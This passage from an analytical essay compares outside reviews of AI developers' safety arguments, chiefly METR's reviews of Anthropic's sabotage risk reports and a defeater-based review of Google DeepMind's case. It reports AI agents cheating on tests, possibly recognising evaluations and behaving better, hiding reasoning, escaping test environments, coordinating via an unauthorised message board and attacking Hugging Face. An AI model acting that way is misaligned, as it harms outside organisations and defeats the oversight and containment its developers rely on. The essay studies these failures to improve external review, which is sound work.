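Also, no second team reviewed the same case without the method, and nobody independent has judged which of the new defeaters are correct. CERN's experts did that for the defeaters in the collider's safety case. Here, the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and a co-inventor of their method helped write up the results. They may well be right about most of their ten defeaters, but they didn't apply their own threshold in the Knight Capital example, and an opponent with access to Google DeepMind's internal documents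 might find other errors.

### How Google DeepMind has responded

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. It might well object that the reviewers applied the wrong standard. They judged the case as support for a decision to deploy the model, though they admitted they could not tell whether it was used that way or was only research. The version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* they consulted describes its critical capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and for illustration only. This objection would excuse the missing hazard log, but not the assumption that severe harm requires both abilities, which the company used again when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro.

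On 17 April 2026, six days before the date on the review, Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). This version adds a "tracked" capability level for stealth and situational awareness, with rules for accepting the risk. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the definition of this level notably vague and finds it unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. The reviewers had made much the same complaint about "basic" situational awareness.

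A model that reaches the new level needs an assessment of its remaining risk before external release or high-risk internal use. The framework calls for a safety case only at the higher, critical levels, so Google DeepMind could assess a stealthy model without writing an argument that outsiders could examine in this way. The company may also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. That shifts the question from whether a model could scheme to whether it would, which the reviewers raised at their first reading but never developed.

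## Outside reviews of frontier AI safety arguments without defeater lists

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, follows no formal procedure for finding defeaters when it reviews Anthropic's safety arguments, but it reads unpublished material and questions Anthropic's staff. The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's case had a formal method but little contact with the developer.

The first argument it reviewed was a trial run. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models committing sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. They made three general claims: Claude Opus 4 is unreliable at long, complex tasks, cannot reliably hide its reasoning during them, and is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. They then went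 through nine routes to sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models. The report is in prose but would be easy to draw as a claim tree.

Three of METR's reviews are detailed enough to compare with the defeater-based review. They are *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk that a model could carry out dangerous research by itself.

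| | Pilot report | Opus 4.6 report | Automated R&D section |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From first draft received to publication | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | 11 February to 12 March 2026 | 6 March to 8 May 2026 |
| Claims rated | 16 | 15 | 5 |
| Significant issues, before and after revision | 6, then 3 | 8, then 6 | 5, then 4 |
| Minor issues, before and after revision | 17, then 9 | 15, then 9 | 4, then 3 |
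| Verdict on the conclusion | Agree | Agree | Agree, but the evidence is inadequate |

### What METR could see and ask

For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, sample data from its tests, and a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR's reviewers could also talk to Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. For Opus 4.6, the reviewers asked more than two dozen questions, some of which took several rounds to settle.

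Early in the pilot, METR also sent Anthropic a list of ten assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on, and asked the company to confirm each one. These would be side claims in a claim tree. One was that training had not made the model's written reasoning look misleadingly innocent. A model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep the intentions but stop writing them down.

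Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Similarly, programmers at QNX remembered the broken rule once someone asked a specific enough question. METR also wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but managed only one interview.

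### Doubts under another name

METR states its doubts explicitly in its reviews and calls them "issues". It attaches each issue to a claim or a quoted sentence, says whether the problem lies in the reasoning or in the information provided, and grades it as minor, significant or critical. The 2026 reviews also list the issues that METR dropped after Anthropic's revisions. In two of these reviews (METR, 2026; METR, 2026), METR advises readers to rely on its review of the report as Anthropic first submitted it. That review shows what was wrong before the revisions.

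These are lists of defeaters, though they are not called that. They differ most from Assurance 2.0 in how they treat an open doubt, which under Assurance 2.0 leaves the top-level claim unsupported. METR defines a significant issue as one that creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the report's main conclusion. It could therefore leave six such issues open for Opus 4.6 and still agree that the risk was very low.

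Unlike Assurance 2.0, METR also records agreement. It rates the quality of the reasoning and information for each main claim, then states whether it agrees. Readers of METR's tables can at least tell that someone considered, for example, the route through rogue internal deployment and was satisfied. The tables don't include the time this took or the reasons for most of the favourable ratings.

In the review of automated R&D, METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate but its conclusion true. METR relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the absence, after months of public use, of any credible report that the model had automated a field of science. That seems reasonable, since someone would probably have noticed and publicized it if a model could do this.

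For Opus 4.6, METR similarly admits that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. The same kind of evidence is weaker here because a model with hidden aims would have reason to avoid incidents.

### The steps that METR disputed

Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate its research was a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. METR pointed out in March that five of the 16 had at first answered that this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers only after Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic had published the original answers in another document, so a careful reader could have found this.

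Two months later, METR reported that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Its March review had said that all five changed their minds. METR learned otherwise only through correspondence with Anthropic, and expected the company to correct its report.

The survey's deeper problem was that the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, the result would have been the same. M's case has the same kind of gap, between 0 successes in 50 runs and "cannot". METR asked for an option such as "below 1%" and a larger sample. It also asked for more neutral wording, because employees could see from the title and introduction that the survey's purpose was to rule a danger in or out.

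METR's strongest objection was to Anthropic's inference that the risk from Opus 4.6 was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR argued that a model could automate all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the research direction, and that this might speed up AI progress enough to cause the same harm. Goodenough and colleagues would write this as the undercutting defeater "unless partial automation is enough".

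The Opus 4.6 review focused on Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and simulated scenarios meant to reveal dangerous goals. METR thought that the model might recognise these scenarios as artificial and behave better in them. It noted that Anthropic's arguments about three of the eight routes to sabotage relied on this assessment, so this weakness affected all three. METR also compared the new report with the pilot report and found that a side claim, the condition that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale, was missing from the new one.

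### What Anthropic changed, and what came back

After the first draft of the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic revised its report and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of these was a request for a clearer statement of the abilities a model would need for sabotage. Some of the other recommendations would take months of work, such as raising the share of Claude's internal coding sessions that Anthropic monitors from 10% to nearly all.

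The largest doubts remained after the revisions. In October 2025, METR called the model's possible awareness of tests a significant issue, and five months later it was METR's main disagreement. The pilot review also recommended finding ways to establish an upper bound on the abilities of models that can work for tens or hundreds of hours. By 2026, Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, and the company relied on the survey instead.

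METR had identified both weaknesses early, but nothing obliged Anthropic to resolve them before its next report. If they had been open defeaters in an Assurance 2.0 case, they would have carried over to the next version. Anthropic might still have accepted them as residual doubts, but it would have had to explain why.

### Other outside reviews in 2026

METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, on misalignment (20 October) and automated R&D (5 November). According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outsider's summary, Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It had also discovered an eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse, which made its earlier rating look too favourable. METR's review of the February report did not cover the sections on chemical and biological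 weapons, so the gap doesn't count against METR's method, but it does show that a careful review of one section gives little assurance about the others.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's August report as an ordinary reader. He complained that the report concedes some objections but keeps its conclusions, and he thought it odd that its core threats exclude cyberattacks. He also noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the report but had not done so.

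Some outside work tests a safeguard directly without reviewing the safety argument. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which two people also found new vulnerabilities. Such tests can confirm a defeater that someone reviewing the argument could only have proposed.

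Embedded evaluators, whom several companies promised in September 2026, may change what reviewers can check. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the six researchers have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic has given up the right to block what they publish. METR's two autumn reviews probably drew little on this access, because its earlier reviews took four to ten weeks and these appeared within three weeks of the announcement.

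Before that, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's 2026 reviews. When a company uses such a veto, the published reviews look more favorable than the full set. METR was free to say that a review was under way, so people would have been able to notice if it never appeared, and Anthropic did allow publication of the harsh review of its survey.

Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which does narrow reviews of biological risk, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam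 Altman, had promised.

### The two kinds of review side by side

The Opus 4.6 review is the closest match to the April 2026 review of Google DeepMind's case, since both concern harm caused by a misaligned model.

| Measure | METR on Opus 4.6 | Defeater-based review of Google DeepMind's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws found | 23 issues before revision, 8 of them significant | 10 new defeaters, about seven of them distinct |
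| Most important flaw | The model may recognise the tests that three routes depend on | Either ability alone may be enough for severe harm |
| Location | A quoted sentence or a named claim | A numbered claim |
| False alarms | Three further doubts that Anthropic could answer privately | Unknown, as nobody independent has checked |
| Time | Two weeks to a first draft, by a small team | About four person-months over three months |

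The counts are hard to compare, because the documents differ and each team used its own criteria for what to list. METR has not published its working hours, so the last row doesn't show which method is faster. Both teams located flaws precisely. The clearest difference is in false alarms. METR could ask the developer whether a doubt had an answer, while Google DeepMind's reviewers mostly had to leave their doubts unresolved.

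Several of METR's findings depended on access to nonpublic information, so no method applied to the published text could have produced them. For example, Anthropic told the reviewers privately that one experiment had methodological problems and that an automated check of its training environments had failed to run on 4% of them. Dialogue also saved work, because METR could request the kind of material that Google DeepMind's reviewers had to reconstruct.

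METR's expertise explains other findings. In its own tests, it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating 19 times and its predecessor five times, though with different equipment and checks. It distrusted the employee survey partly because its earlier experiments had shown how badly people judge the effect of AI on their own work.

The remaining objections, such as the one about partial automation, could be found by reading the text and thinking about it. A reviewer required to write down every inference would very likely have found the partial automation objection, but METR found it without that requirement.

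METR may have missed other steps of this kind. The pilot report listed nine routes to sabotage, and the Opus 4.6 report listed eight, omitting leaks that harm the developer. In both reviews, METR judged it sound to infer low overall risk from low risk on every listed route, and its second review does not discuss the omitted route. Assurance 2.0 would have required evidence that the list was complete.

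In the pilot, Anthropic's internal team and METR reviewed the same report, which could have given a better measure of what both kinds of reader miss. But METR received the internal review soon after starting its own, so the two lists of findings were not independent enough for capture-recapture.

### What the summer of 2026 tested

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July while trying, according to Tom's Guide, to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also reached the open internet from test environments and had entered the real systems of outside organisations. The developers had assumed that these environments were isolated. A good review should question this assumption in any safety argument that contains it.

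OpenAI does not appear to have published any safety argument for running those tests, so reviewers had no claim about isolation to challenge, whatever their method. Anthropic had published arguments about sabotage, including routes in which a model escapes the company's control or runs unauthorised copies of itself inside the company. METR agreed that both routes added little risk for Opus 4.6. In describing the argument, METR mentions security and monitoring safeguards but no claim that test environments were sealed. Anthropic could also fairly reply that its report was about actions that lead to catastrophe, and that these incidents were less serious.

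The closest doubt METR raised in its review was minor. Anthropic had argued that the model would get no higher security permissions than a single employee, and METR replied that a model could probably find many more weaknesses to exploit than any one employee. METR dropped the issue after Anthropic revised its report. It had also listed cheating among the model's misaligned behaviours, and treated such behaviour as a sign that worse might have gone undetected. The reviewers had therefore noted both a tendency to cheat and an ability to find weaknesses, but nobody connected these with the barriers meant to contain a model during a test.

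Others had raised the doubt in general terms. METR argued in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before public release. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case had also considered a badly isolated test environment, but did not list it as a defeater. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users, broke out of test environments or faked results, although METR published this after the attack.

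Even so, one of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a surprise. The investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. Someone who doubted the isolation might still not have expected that. OpenAI released its own findings on the same day, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists what the company had still not disclosed.

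The timing of reviews was also an obstacle. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A safety case that covers only a finished model's use could not have caught it either, with or without defeaters. A reviewer might object that the scope is too narrow, as Google DeepMind's reviewers did, but cannot examine a missing argument about earlier stages of development.

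If OpenAI had written a defeater list, the step from "the test runs in an isolated environment" to "the agents cannot affect anyone outside" would have invited the defeater "unless the environment is not isolated". That defeater is obvious in hindsight, but in June an engineer might well have answered it with a network diagram and marked it refuted. A credible answer would have required someone to try to escape the environment, as METR's staff tried to get past the monitors. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee containment under current systems, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.
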